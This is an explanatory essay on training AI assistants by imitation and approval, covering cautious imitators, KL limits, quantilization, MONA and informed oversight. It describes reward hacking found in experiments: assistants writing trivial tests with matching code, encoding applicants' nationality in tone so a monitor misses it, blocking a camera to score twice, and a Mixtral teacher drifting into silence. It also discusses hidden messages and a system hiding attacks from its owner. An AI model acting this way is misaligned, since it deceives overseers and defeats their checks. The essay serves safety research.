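An imitator is least accurate while it is still learning. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that starts out ignorant, acts in the real world from the beginning, and asks the demonstrator to take over when its plausible models of her predict different actions. Earlier guarantees, including the one for DAgger, assume that the task can restart after a failure, but a sales representative who offends a client, for example, cannot restart the relationship.

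The imitator begins with a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following, and gives each a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Whenever she acts, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to her action, and rescales the weights. It takes seriously only the top policies. A policy counts as one of these if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every policy ranked above it, so a smaller α lets more policies in. The imitator then takes each action a with the lowest probability that any top policy gives it:

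p(a) = min π(a | history)

These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability:

θ = 1 − Σ p(a)

Suppose two policies remain plausible when a client requests a meeting. One accepts with probability 0.7 and declines with probability 0.3, and the other accepts with probability 0.6 and declines with probability 0.4. The imitator accepts with probability 0.6, declines with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.1. If the second policy instead accepted with probability 0.1 and declined with probability 0.9, the imitator would ask with probability 0.6.

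Cohen and colleagues tried this in a small simulation. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client quits once it becomes clear that the recommendations don't follow the pattern she wants. The imitator considered about half a million policies. In each of 20 runs of 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 steps called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or on about 4% of those steps, and no client quit in any run.

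The guarantee depends on w, the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy stays among the top policies forever. As long as it does, any event that would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. Meanwhile, the chance of asking falls towards zero, because the expected total of θ³ over all time has a finite limit, where |A| is the number of possible actions:

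E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

The protection comes from using the lowest probability that any of the compared policies gives an action. If the true policy is among them, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose an action without asking. Asking can raise the action's total probability slightly, because the demonstrator may then choose it too. If the first policy in the meeting example is the true one, the client gets a refusal with probability 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33, compared with 0.30 from the demonstrator. Each step can multiply the probability of an action by up to 1 + θ, and these factors compound over a long task.

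As a result, the proven limits are very weak. With ten possible actions, a true policy with a prior weight of one in a thousand, an α of one in 100,000 and a task of 1,000 steps, the limit on the probability of a bad event falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing it is less than about 1 in 10 to the power of 270 million. In practice, the theorem protects against things she would never do but gives almost no protection against things she would do rarely. The limit on how much the imitator asks her for help is also very loose. For the restaurant simulation it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if every policy starts with equal weight, although the imitator needed only a few hundred answers.

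The theorem also depends on demanding assumptions. The true policy has to be on the list, and Cohen and colleagues accepted that a computer model of a demonstrator will always differ somewhat from the real one. The developer has to set α well below w without knowing w. Because of this, the limits grow with the fourth power of 1/w, although an initial period of pure demonstration can raise the true policy's weight. The result about unlikely events also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, so that guarantee would fail if clients treated an AI's emails differently. The demonstrator must always be available, because the questions become rarer but may never stop.

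Some restriction on the demonstrator is unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies learners that can make irreparable mistakes. It proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking its mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are recoverable, the paper gives an algorithm whose rate of asking for help and shortfall compared with the mentor both approach zero over time.

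### How quickly safety is lost when the copy is inexact

In the exchange that MIRI published, Yudkowsky was willing to give people such as Christiano "the keys to the universe", expecting them to hand the keys back later. An exact copy would deserve the same trust. Yudkowsky also described two inexact copies, a slightly less intelligent Christiano and one that merely passes for human. The first would deserve most of that trust, because we know what kind of mistakes to expect from it. If we asked it for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, it might write a slow one or give up, but it would have no more reason than Christiano to hide something in the code. We could not assume the same of the copy that merely passes for human.

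The loss used in cloning doesn't separate the two cases well. Suppose a clone matches its overseer perfectly except that, one time in a thousand, it does something she would never do. The KL divergence between them, with the human first, is −log(0.999), or about 0.001 per action. Judges who examined 100 of the clone's actions would have a 90% chance of seeing no lapse. Over 1,000 actions, the clone has a 63% chance of at least one. If the lapses are random, most may be harmless, but a hidden planner that could choose when to lapse would need only one to cause harm.

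The divergence in this example is infinite when the clone comes first. If its assumptions hold, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theorem limits the divergence in this direction, so their imitator may fail to do some things the demonstrator would do, but it will not do anything the demonstrator would never do. Its errors would therefore be more like those of a less able Christiano.

The difference also matters when developers use a clone to restrain another system. They commonly train language models by reinforcement learning while keeping them close to a model that only predicts text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, showed that this is unreliable when the predictor is an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages over its models of the person. Staying close to such an imitator rules out actions it knows the person would never take, but not actions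 it is unsure about. An imitator that uses the lowest probability its models give, instead of the average, rules out both, but it may also rule out nearly everything else, so that the system can do little without human help.

Christiano did not plan to rely on perfect imitation, so he needed other defences against hidden side effects. He wanted a more capable overseer and a way to find in advance the situations in which the imitator would behave badly. He considered both hard problems. He wrote that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible.

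### Whether a clone can keep learning

In 2025 the alignment researchers Steven Byrnes and Cole Wyeth argued about whether a clone could learn a new job the way a person can, starting out poor at it and becoming expert after a few years. Wyeth had relied on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion in a proposal for training a series of increasingly capable advisers. Byrnes accepted that imitation can copy a person as she is at one moment, but doubted that it can copy how she figures out new things over weeks and months. If it can't, her clone would lack much of what made her useful.

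Byrnes proposed a test using AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero trains until it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, about the level of a human grandmaster, and then stops. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is then trained on the record of AlphaZero's progress from 0 to 2500. The transformer has to extrapolate the improvement by itself, with no further changes to its weights and no self-play. Byrnes was sure that it would not reach 3500, a rating far beyond any human, although AlphaZero would have reached it with more training. He thought that extending a person's progress in a new field would fail for the same reason.

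Wyeth at first agreed that the chess claim was "certainly false". When Byrnes asked why human learning should be any easier to copy, Wyeth said he had not realised the question was about future imitation systems. He thought those would succeed if they had the same chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero does. This changes the test considerably, because Byrnes had ruled out further play. Another participant sketched how a language model could write out board positions, look a few moves ahead and correct its own estimates, but this model also updated its weights as it went along.

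Byrnes saw a dilemma in relying on clones for safety. A clone that cannot keep learning will fall behind, but one with a separate learning process added is no longer purely an imitator, so Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer covers it. He imagined a Pac-Man player trained to copy people who are kind to the game's ghosts. If the developer then trains it by reinforcement learning to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind to them. Wyeth replied that he had no second objective in mind. People learn, he argued, so a sufficiently faithful imitation of a person would learn as that person does, and the developer could train it to do so by imitation alone.

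Byrnes argued his side in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He granted that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could copy any learning process. But a real imitator is usually a transformer whose weights stay fixed after training, so it would have to reproduce in its temporary internal activity what another system achieves by changing its weights over millions of steps. He thought a language model could imitate "Joe today", or Joe after a month of studying an introductory branch of mathematics already in its training data. He did not think it could imitate the way Joe changes during that month well enough to build up a field nobody has written about.

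Several readers objected that a language model can write notes to itself and read them later, so it doesn't have to do all its learning in a single pass through the network. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook to consult. He predicted that the model could not make progress on hard problems, because each concept in the book depends on earlier ones and the model would approach them afresh with every word it wrote. One objector thought further training could teach a model to write explanations that it could absorb quickly in later passes. Nobody had run the experiment, and the achievements of current models don't settle the matter, because their developers also train them by reinforcement learning.

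The most relevant experiments train a transformer to imitate another system's learning history. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) reports that a transformer trained this way can improve at a task with its weights fixed, and can do so from less data than the original learner needed. Its main limitation is that most tasks of interest have long episodes, so they need models that can handle much longer histories. Byrnes questioned whether the result showed that the transformer had learned how to learn. In his analogy, someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game boss may then win in five minutes, but has learned only how to beat that boss. He suggested cutting off the training history well before the original learner reaches its best performance, to see whether the imitator keeps improving past that point. A reader thought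 a later paper had shown such an improvement, but withdrew the claim after looking at its graph again.

By the end, Wyeth agreed that fixed weights are probably not enough, and Byrnes agreed that imitation could in principle find the human learning algorithm if a developer wrote down a family of algorithms that included it. Byrnes then asked why Wyeth would need anything more elaborate than a million copies of Joe working on AI safety at 100 times human speed. Wyeth answered that it may be hard to imitate a person faithfully for 1,000 years. No human has lived that long, so it isn't clear what a faithful imitation would do.

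## Combining imitation with the overseer's approval

Cloning limits an assistant to its overseer's abilities, while approval-based training also rewards actions that merely look good to her. Researchers have tried several ways to get the benefits of both.

### Acting on predicted approval

An approval-directed assistant takes the action it expects the overseer to rate highest. She rates only a sample of actions, and the assistant learns from those ratings to predict how she would rate the rest.

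Most of the ratings are hypothetical, so they can be based on conditions that would be impractical, such as the overseer thinking for several hours about one email. The overseer can also rate very small steps. In Christiano's example on Arbital, the overseer of a chess program rates its choices about which lines of play to explore as well as its final moves. A program that makes billions of small choices, each as sensible as the overseer's would be with plenty of time, could play far better than she does.

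The assistant's behaviour depends on how the overseer sets the ratings. Suppose it must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it expects her to know whether the bridge is sound. If she gives 1 to whichever action is best given what she knows, and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the assistant crosses. If she instead gives 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0.9 for waiting and −100 for crossing one that collapses, the expected rating for crossing falls to −0.01, so the assistant waits. Christiano thought she should also penalise the assistant for taking risks it didn't know were safe, which is easier if she can see what it was thinking.

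He expected mistakes in this set-up to be fairly harmless. If the overseer is tired and rates actions carelessly, the assistant becomes careless too but doesn't start working against her. He was less sure that developers could build an intelligent assistant of this kind without giving it internal goals. It might plan its own calculations to predict ratings well, and that planning could serve some other goal. He proposed making the internal steps approval-directed as well, so that the assistant performs a calculation only if the overseer would approve of it.

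An assistant that searches for the email its overseer would rate highest will tend to find her mistakes. If she overrates a few emails out of thousands, the one with the top rating is especially likely to be among them. A weak assistant rarely comes up with such emails, but language models write well enough to make a bad plan sound reasonable. The digital twin studies suggest that language models also copy individuals poorly, so neither approval nor imitation alone suits these models.

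### Meeting halfway

For such systems, Christiano proposed an approach he called meeting halfway, in which the human behaves in ways that are easier to copy. He described it on Arbital as a game with three players. Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the assistant in training, and Eva is another AI system that acts as an evaluator.

In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt the same task, and Eva guesses who made which attempt. Hugh must always complete the task while trying to make Eva think he is Arthur. Arthur doesn't need to know what the task is for. He only tries to make Eva think he is Hugh, and he gains a point when she guesses wrong and loses one when she guesses right. All three adjust to one another over many rounds.

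The game would help the robot whose best way to imitate a human was to knock its blocks over. Hugh would stack his blocks slowly, as the robot has to, so Eva could no longer identify him by his speed. If the stack collapsed, she would know she was watching Arthur, because Hugh always finishes his. Arthur would then do best to stack slowly too.

Play continues until nobody can improve. Suppose Arthur is still failing at the task at that point. Christiano assumed that Eva can tell success from failure, so she can tell Arthur from Hugh. Her test also divides all the successful ways of doing the task into those she attributes to Hugh and those she attributes to Arthur. Arthur cannot find a successful method in Hugh's group, because he would have used it to fool her, and Hugh cannot find one in Arthur's group. Arthur can therefore learn the task unless Eva can find a division that leaves both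 of them stuck.

Christiano called what Hugh and Arthur can achieve without such a division their "intersection". It can be much weaker than either of them. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but Eva can always tell them apart, so the intersection cannot move at all. If Hugh can also crawl, he can cross the room that way and Arthur can learn from him. Similarly, an overseer who usually settles disputes by telephone would have to use email if her assistant can only write.

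Hugh has to understand Eva, because he can adapt only if he knows how she tells him from Arthur. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the AI player cannot learn to. Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. Arthur then wastes his effort on stars and scores few points, even if he could otherwise have scored as well as the human. If Hugh can see Eva's rule, he stops collecting stars, Eva has to look for another difference, and the process repeats.

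Hugh could read Eva's rule directly if it were a simple weighted sum of features. With a more complicated Eva, he might need detailed feedback on each attempt, or explanations she has learned to give. He may also need AI tools to act like Arthur. For instance, he could steer a character by choosing points for it to move to, so that its path between them doesn't look human.

Playing every round with a human would take too much labour, so Christiano wanted Arthur to act alone most of the time. Occasionally the system would pause before carrying out Arthur's action. Hugh would produce his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva would guess which action was whose. Arthur would choose every action as if it might be checked this way.

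Nobody in the game receives a reward for results in the world, and Hugh makes all the decisions about how to achieve the task. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she will attribute it to Arthur, which gives him a reason to avoid it. But all of this depends on Eva, because Arthur can fool her with a bad financial plan if she cannot tell it from a good one. Experiments with generative adversarial networks, which train one network to fool another, had already shown that the two need to stay roughly equal in ability. Christiano also conceded in Arbital's *Imitation and justification* that the demonstrator's efforts to help may not be enough.

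### Staying close to a clone

Another option is to train the assistant for approval but limit how far it may depart from a clone. Let c(a) be the probability that the clone takes action a, and R(a) the score that the overseer, or a model of her, gives it. The developer trains the policy π to maximise

E[R(a)] − β · KL(π ‖ c)

where β sets the cost of departing from the clone. The best policy is

π\*(a) = c(a) · exp(R(a)/β) / Z

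where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π\*.

Suppose a client complains that nobody came to a meeting. The overseer scores the possible replies sensibly, except that she believes one that falsely denies arranging the meeting.

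| Reply | Score | Clone | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise | 6 | 90% | 53.4% | 9.7% | 0.01% |
| Apologise and offer a new time | 8 | 9.9% | 43.4% | 58.2% | 3.2% |
| Deny arranging the meeting | 10 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 32.1% | 96.8% |

With β at 1, the assistant offers a new time much more often than the clone does and seldom lies, but with β at 0.25 it nearly always lies. The developer has to choose β without knowing which scores are wrong, because if she knew, she could correct them. The only replies ruled out at every setting are those to which the clone gives a probability of exactly zero.

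Quantilization directly limits how much each action's probability can increase. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), to address the danger that an AI system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the clone's probability. It then chooses among them in proportion to the clone's probabilities. In the example, the two highest-scoring replies make up exactly 10% of the clone's probability, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 offers a new time in 99% of cases and lies in 1%.

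Dividing by q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. For any harm h(a) that is never negative, it follows that

Σ π(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ c(a) h(a)

Suppose one in 100,000 of the clone's emails leaks a secret, at a cost of $1 million. The clone's expected harm is $10 per email, so the expected harm from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most $100 per email. This limit holds even if the developer never thought of leaks and the emails that leak secrets happen to score highly. Taylor also proved that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the clone's expected harm, no other policy with the same guarantee can have a higher expected score.

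A simple approximation is to have the clone write ten drafts and send the one with the highest score. The harm from that draft cannot exceed the combined harm from sending all ten, so expected harm again rises at most tenfold. Training one model to behave like a quantilizer is harder, and a participant in a Forethought newsletter discussion called it an open problem.

The two kinds of limit differ most for very unlikely actions. This quantilizer's KL divergence from the clone is log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If the clone takes an action once in a million times, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000. A policy limited only by a KL divergence of 2.3 nats could take the same action about 20% of the time, because KL divergence is an average and a single action could account for all of it.

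Quantilization is more restrictive in return. A plan that the clone would produce once in a million tries stays rare unless q is about one in a million, and at that setting the assistant could do up to a million times as much harm as the clone. The limit on harm also weakens quickly if the assistant quantilizes each step separately. Over ten emails with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence could become 10 billion times as likely as under the clone. To keep the factor at ten, the assistant has to rank whole sequences of emails and choose among those.

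### How a limit based on a clone can fail

Both methods measure harm and distance relative to the clone, not the person it copies. Cohen and colleagues, including Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, showed why this matters even when the clone is a very good predictor.

Training a clone makes KL(person ‖ clone) small, and the limit on the assistant makes KL(assistant ‖ clone) small. KL(assistant ‖ person) can still be infinite, because the clone may rarely do things the person would never do, and the assistant may do them too.

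Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian clone that considers every policy a computer could carry out, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. For any policy that fits the person's records, a slightly longer program behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the highest score. If the addition takes Δ bits, this program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. The records cannot lower that ratio, because both programs predict them equally well.

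An assistant can therefore start pursuing the score once the event happens, and this adds about Δ bits of divergence in total, however long it continues. For a switch that takes 20 bits to describe, the added divergence is about 13.9 nats. Δ is small when the score and the event are simple to describe, and a score that just adds up rewards is very simple.

More demonstrations hardly help because, although they make some new events familiar, simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, much as self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

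They tested parts of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a teacher and was trained by reinforcement learning, rewarded for positive sentiment in a student's replies. Mixtral without this training played the student and also served as the clone. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the teacher was allowed to diverge from the clone by a total of 10 or 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of these exchanges. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of them trying to establish the same pattern and partly succeeded. The first few replies used most of the nats, because after some silence the clone also predicts more silence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing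 pairs of transcripts, preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of cases and to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%.

An allowance of 10 nats is enough for the assistant to switch completely to behaviour that the clone shows in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they concluded that the clone overestimated how likely people are to do so. The experiment shows that a developer should look at the total divergence over a conversation, because a single switch to bad behaviour can add little to the average per token. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

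Cohen and colleagues propose fixing this by replacing the ordinary clone with the cautious imitator that asks for help. If the assumptions behind it hold, KL(assistant ‖ imitator) is at least as large as KL(assistant ‖ person), so limiting the first also limits the second. They could not test this, because nobody knew how to build a practical version of the imitator.

A clone can also cause trouble by being too certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines clones that choose continuous actions, such as steering angles, from a bell curve. In situations far from the demonstrations, the curve may become very narrow around a poor action. Steering 5 degrees away from the curve's centre adds 0.5 nats to the divergence if the standard deviation is 5 degrees, but 1,250 nats if it is 0.1 degrees. The larger penalty pulls the assistant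 back towards the clone's mistake.

### MONA's short horizon and far-sighted approval

MONA, the method from Google DeepMind that rewards each action separately, limits how far ahead training optimises instead of how far the assistant may move from a clone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aimed it at multi-step reward hacking, in which the assistant earns a high reward in an unwanted way through at least two steps that would not work separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it gives an early step credit for later rewards. MONA instead chooses the action that maximises

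r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

Here r_now is the immediate reward, and r_approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. She makes this estimate without seeing what happens afterwards. The assistant can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to her. It also still has an incentive to mislead her about the current step, so MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step.

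In one of the three test environments, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write tests for a programming problem and then code that passed them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the assistant learned to write tests that all had the same answer, and then code that returned that answer. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced better code, though its measured reward was lower.

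This result depended partly on the rater. In his interview with Filan, Lindner explained that if the rater had cared only about correctness, trivial tests would have scored as well as thorough ones, so MONA would have given the assistant no reason to prefer either. He thought the rater slightly preferred thorough tests even without being told to, and that a human rater would too. The team had not tested a reward for correctness alone. They also had to penalise long programs to discourage a single-step hack, writing code that stored the answer to each test.

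In another environment, the assistant rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the assistant hid the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances as worrying, and the monitor almost never noticed. Changing the nationality on an application changed the decision with ordinary reinforcement learning but not with MONA, and the assistant trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without that information.

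The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which the assistant should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the assistant can block its view with a box and then score twice. In the neural-network version, ordinary reinforcement learning led to this hack in 91.5% of runs and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA, with approval computed from a well-behaved policy, never led to the hack and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of runs. MONA also removed the camera-blocking behaviour when training started from a policy that already had it.

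Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in Camera Dropbox. Longer horizons made hacking more common, but the assistant needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well when errors were added to the approval. Even with large errors, there was a horizon at which the assistant did the task well without hacking.

The hacking returned when approval was based on actual results. In the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the job and used its score as the approval. The assistant learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality. A prediction market could cause the same problem, since traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why it scored well.

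### What MONA gives up

MONA is less restrictive than cloning. If approval equals the expected future reward when an expert takes over after the current action, a perfectly trained MONA assistant does at least as well as the expert. It can improve on the expert's choice at every step, whereas a clone can only match the expert. Farquhar and colleagues proved this for the reward the developer measures, which may differ from what the developer wants.

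Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA loses both the good and the bad plans that people cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly in advance, so MONA would probably not have learned it. In the coding task, the extra reward that ordinary reinforcement learning earned came from cheating, so the experiments don't show how much useful ability MONA would lose on a task where strange plans really are better. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, where developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking.

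Filan raised the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer judging a first step has to imagine where it leads, and may be wrong. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and she approves the opening paragraph because she expects a bestseller, but the book will be propaganda for AI. Her approval then rewards the first step of a long-term plan, even though training optimises only one step at a time. Lindner's general defence is that a hack's first step has to look at least as good to her as the first step of an honest plan, and the first steps of hacks usually look odd. This is more reassuring about hacks that an assistant finds by accident than about an assistant that already plans ahead and knows what she likes.

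The experiments with the best results used approval that a developer could calculate exactly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this with approval from simple models trained to predict whether an action was part of intended behaviour or hacking. His best run showed no hacking, but the assistant did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. An assistant that usually fails has little chance to hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. His models also needed labelled examples of hacking, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise hacking.

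By July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety team was focusing most of its oversight work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes MONA as an alternative to strengthening the overseer and reports no new experiments with it. Shah and Farquhar still considered MONA competitive, because an assistant trained with it has reason to carry out long plans whose benefits the overseer can recognise and forecast.

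## Judging the work of an assistant that thinks differently

An overseer who rates an assistant's actions has to be able to tell good ones from bad ones. Christiano used the term "informed oversight" for the problem of making sure that she can. To do this, she has to know everything the assistant knew that bears on whether its action is good.

### What the overseer has to know

In Arbital's formal version, an assistant A produces an output y, and an overseer B gives it a reward B(y). The output also has a true value U(y), which B may not be able to work out. Training pushes A towards outputs with a high expected reward, while B wants A to do its best to produce outputs with a high true value. These aims coincide if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A. Roughly, this means that A cannot use anything it knows to predict how the score will be wrong:

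E[U(y) − B(y) | what A knows] = 0, for every y that A could produce

Each output's expected reward then equals its expected value, so the output with the highest expected reward is the best as far as A can tell.

The condition allows large errors. An overseer who scores emails two points too high or too low at random still meets it, because the assistant can't predict which emails she will score too high. She fails to meet it if she doesn't know that a supplier has gone bankrupt but the assistant does. The assistant can then predict that she will score a plan to order from that supplier too high, and training will favour such plans.

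Greater general ability doesn't close this gap. In the earlier Sudoku example, the stronger overseer still can't tell whether the squares she receives belong to a solution. Another of Arbital's examples uses a one-way function O, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose B values a string y only if y = O(111x) for some x. The assistant can pick any x, put 111 in front of it and apply O. B sees only the result, which looks like any other string, so B has no good way to score it.

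### When only badness can be proved

In both examples the assistant can justify its answer, either by showing B the completed grid or by revealing x so that B can compute O(111x) and compare. B only has to withhold reward from any answer that comes without this proof.

Arbital reverses the second example to get a harder problem. B now values strings that are *not* equal to O(111x) for any short x. The assistant is supposed to pick a string at random, but B can't distinguish a random string from a bad one. Someone who knows the right x can prove in one step that a string is bad, but nobody has a short proof that a string is good. A similar problem arises if B wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages but can't detect such messages. B then has to give every picture the same score, which either rewards the pictures with messages or fails to reward the ones without.

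A personal assistant can prove some claims with a single piece of evidence, but not others. If it tells its client that a meeting room is free, it can attach the booking page. If it says that a 400-page contract contains nothing that will hurt him, no single page can prove that, although one bad clause would disprove it. An unsigned comment on Arbital's page adds that realistic questions will have many arguments on both sides, and that the hard part is bringing out the negative ones.

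Yudkowsky's example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but might also do something else is a problem of this harder kind. In the exchange that MIRI published, he called it the "X-and-only-X" problem. X is a property that a developer can easily test, such as solving the cube, but she wants a program optimised for X and nothing else. Yudkowsky expected this to put careful developers at a disadvantage, because they would have to solve new basic problems before training, while a team satisfied with any program that does X could start as soon as it had the test. He thought difficulties of this sort could together add two years to a safe project.

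In Christiano's slightly different account of the cause, training selects only for X but may produce a system that pursues another goal, Y, and the system's actions will then serve both. He therefore wanted a more capable overseer that could see the assistant's thinking.

### Looking at the reasoning and asking for explanations

If B could see A's thought processes as well as its output, B could use all the information A had. Arbital objects that B would then have to understand something about how A's mind is built, so each new design could need its own solution. Arbital also considers making A generate its output by a provably random procedure. This would deal with the reversed one-way function, but it doesn't seem to extend to very different problems.

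Christiano suggested that the assistant could share weights with a second model that generates explanations. A neural network's weights hold what it has learned, so the second model would have access to the same knowledge as the assistant. But the developer still has to train that model to explain, and the overseer has to judge whether an explanation left anything out, when there is again no short proof that it didn't.

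Rewarding the assistant for explaining itself creates a conflict, because an explanation that reveals a flaw lowers the plan's score. Suppose a plan looks worth 9 points to the overseer until she learns about a flaw, and then looks worth 3. An honest plan with no flaw is worth 8. If she gives up to 4 points for an informative explanation, the assistant gets 7 (3 + 4) for presenting the flawed plan and explaining it, but 9 for presenting it without explanation. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders proposed scoring the plan before reading its explanation, but in light of all previous explanations, and rewarding only new information. The assistant then gets 13 (9 + 4) the first time it presents the flawed plan with its explanation. If it tries again, the overseer already knows about the flaw and the explanation adds nothing new, so the assistant gets 3 and would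 do better with the honest plan.

The proposal works only if the overseer can generalise from one explanation to a whole class of flaws. Saunders also pointed out that an assistant may learn to exploit a flaw well before it learns to explain it, and that nobody could detect the misalignment in the meantime. The assistant would also be harder to train, because each kind of explanation is rewarded only once. According to the comment on Arbital, if the assistant also chooses the action, rewarding explanations may lead it to choose one because there is a lot to explain about it. In the example above, the flawed plan with its explanation earns more reward the first time than the honest plan does.

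### Rare detection and large penalties

An overseer who usually can't detect a forbidden action may still be able to deter it. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, suggested making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. He credited the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that punishments should be larger when they are less certain. If undetected work earns at most 1, and a check catches a forbidden action with probability p and imposes a penalty of 1/p, the expected reward for that action is at most

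(1 − p) · 1 − p · (1/p) = −p

A large enough penalty can deter an assistant from misbehaving, however small the chance of catching it. For example, an assistant writes essays using a library of 10,000 books, and the overseer wants to prevent plagiarism. She compares each essay with one book chosen at random. If the assistant copies from a single book, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being caught, so a penalty of 10,000 is enough to deter it.

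The side effects arise because the assistant can be unsure whether its work is original. Suppose it thinks that an essay on Shakespeare has a 1% chance of accidentally resembling existing work, in which case it would resemble 50 books. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 50/10,000 × 10,000, or 0.5. An essay on an obscure blog post might carry the same 1% risk but would resemble only one book, for an expected penalty of 0.01. The assistant therefore avoids Shakespeare, even if the client would value that essay more. The scheme thus gives it a reason to prefer actions whose faults, if any, would be hard to find. Setting each penalty by dividing by the actual chance of detection would remove that incentive, because the expected penalty would be 0.01 for both essays. But Saunders admitted that an overseer will rarely know this chance, and that a cautious estimate solves only part of the problem.

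The overseer also needs a check that could work if she is lucky. In the reversed one-way function example, she could guess x. She will guess a 20-bit x correctly about one time in a million, but her chance of guessing a 200-bit x is so small that the penalty has to be about 10⁶⁰. Saunders assumed that the assistant understands the penalty correctly, but a system that learns by trial and error may never experience such a rare penalty.

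### What it costs to reject whatever the overseer doesn't understand

The simplest remedy is for the overseer to give a low rating to any action whose rationale she can't follow. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written extensively about alignment, asked Christiano why this wasn't enough. This rule would limit the assistant to what the overseer can understand, but she becomes more capable with each round of IDA, so she could approve more later.

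Christiano answered that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he suspected that much intelligent human behaviour works for such reasons. An overseer who rejects these actions may not understand them until several rounds later, when the assistant will have found more sophisticated actions that she can't follow either. Her assistant would therefore always lag behind those of less careful developers, and Christiano wanted a method that could compete with theirs.

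Dai suggested that the overseer doesn't need to know why an action works if she can see that it does. Christiano replied that this brings back the original problem, because the assistant may know why an action that looks successful actually failed. He gave the example of an AI system that protects a computer network and earns a reward whenever its owner concludes that nobody attacked. The system could earn the reward by stopping attacks or by hiding them from the owner.

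Christiano also doubted that an overseer could apply the rule, because actions don't divide neatly into those she understands and those she doesn't. Any real action has many consequences she can foresee and many she can't, so a rule against unforeseen consequences would forbid every action.

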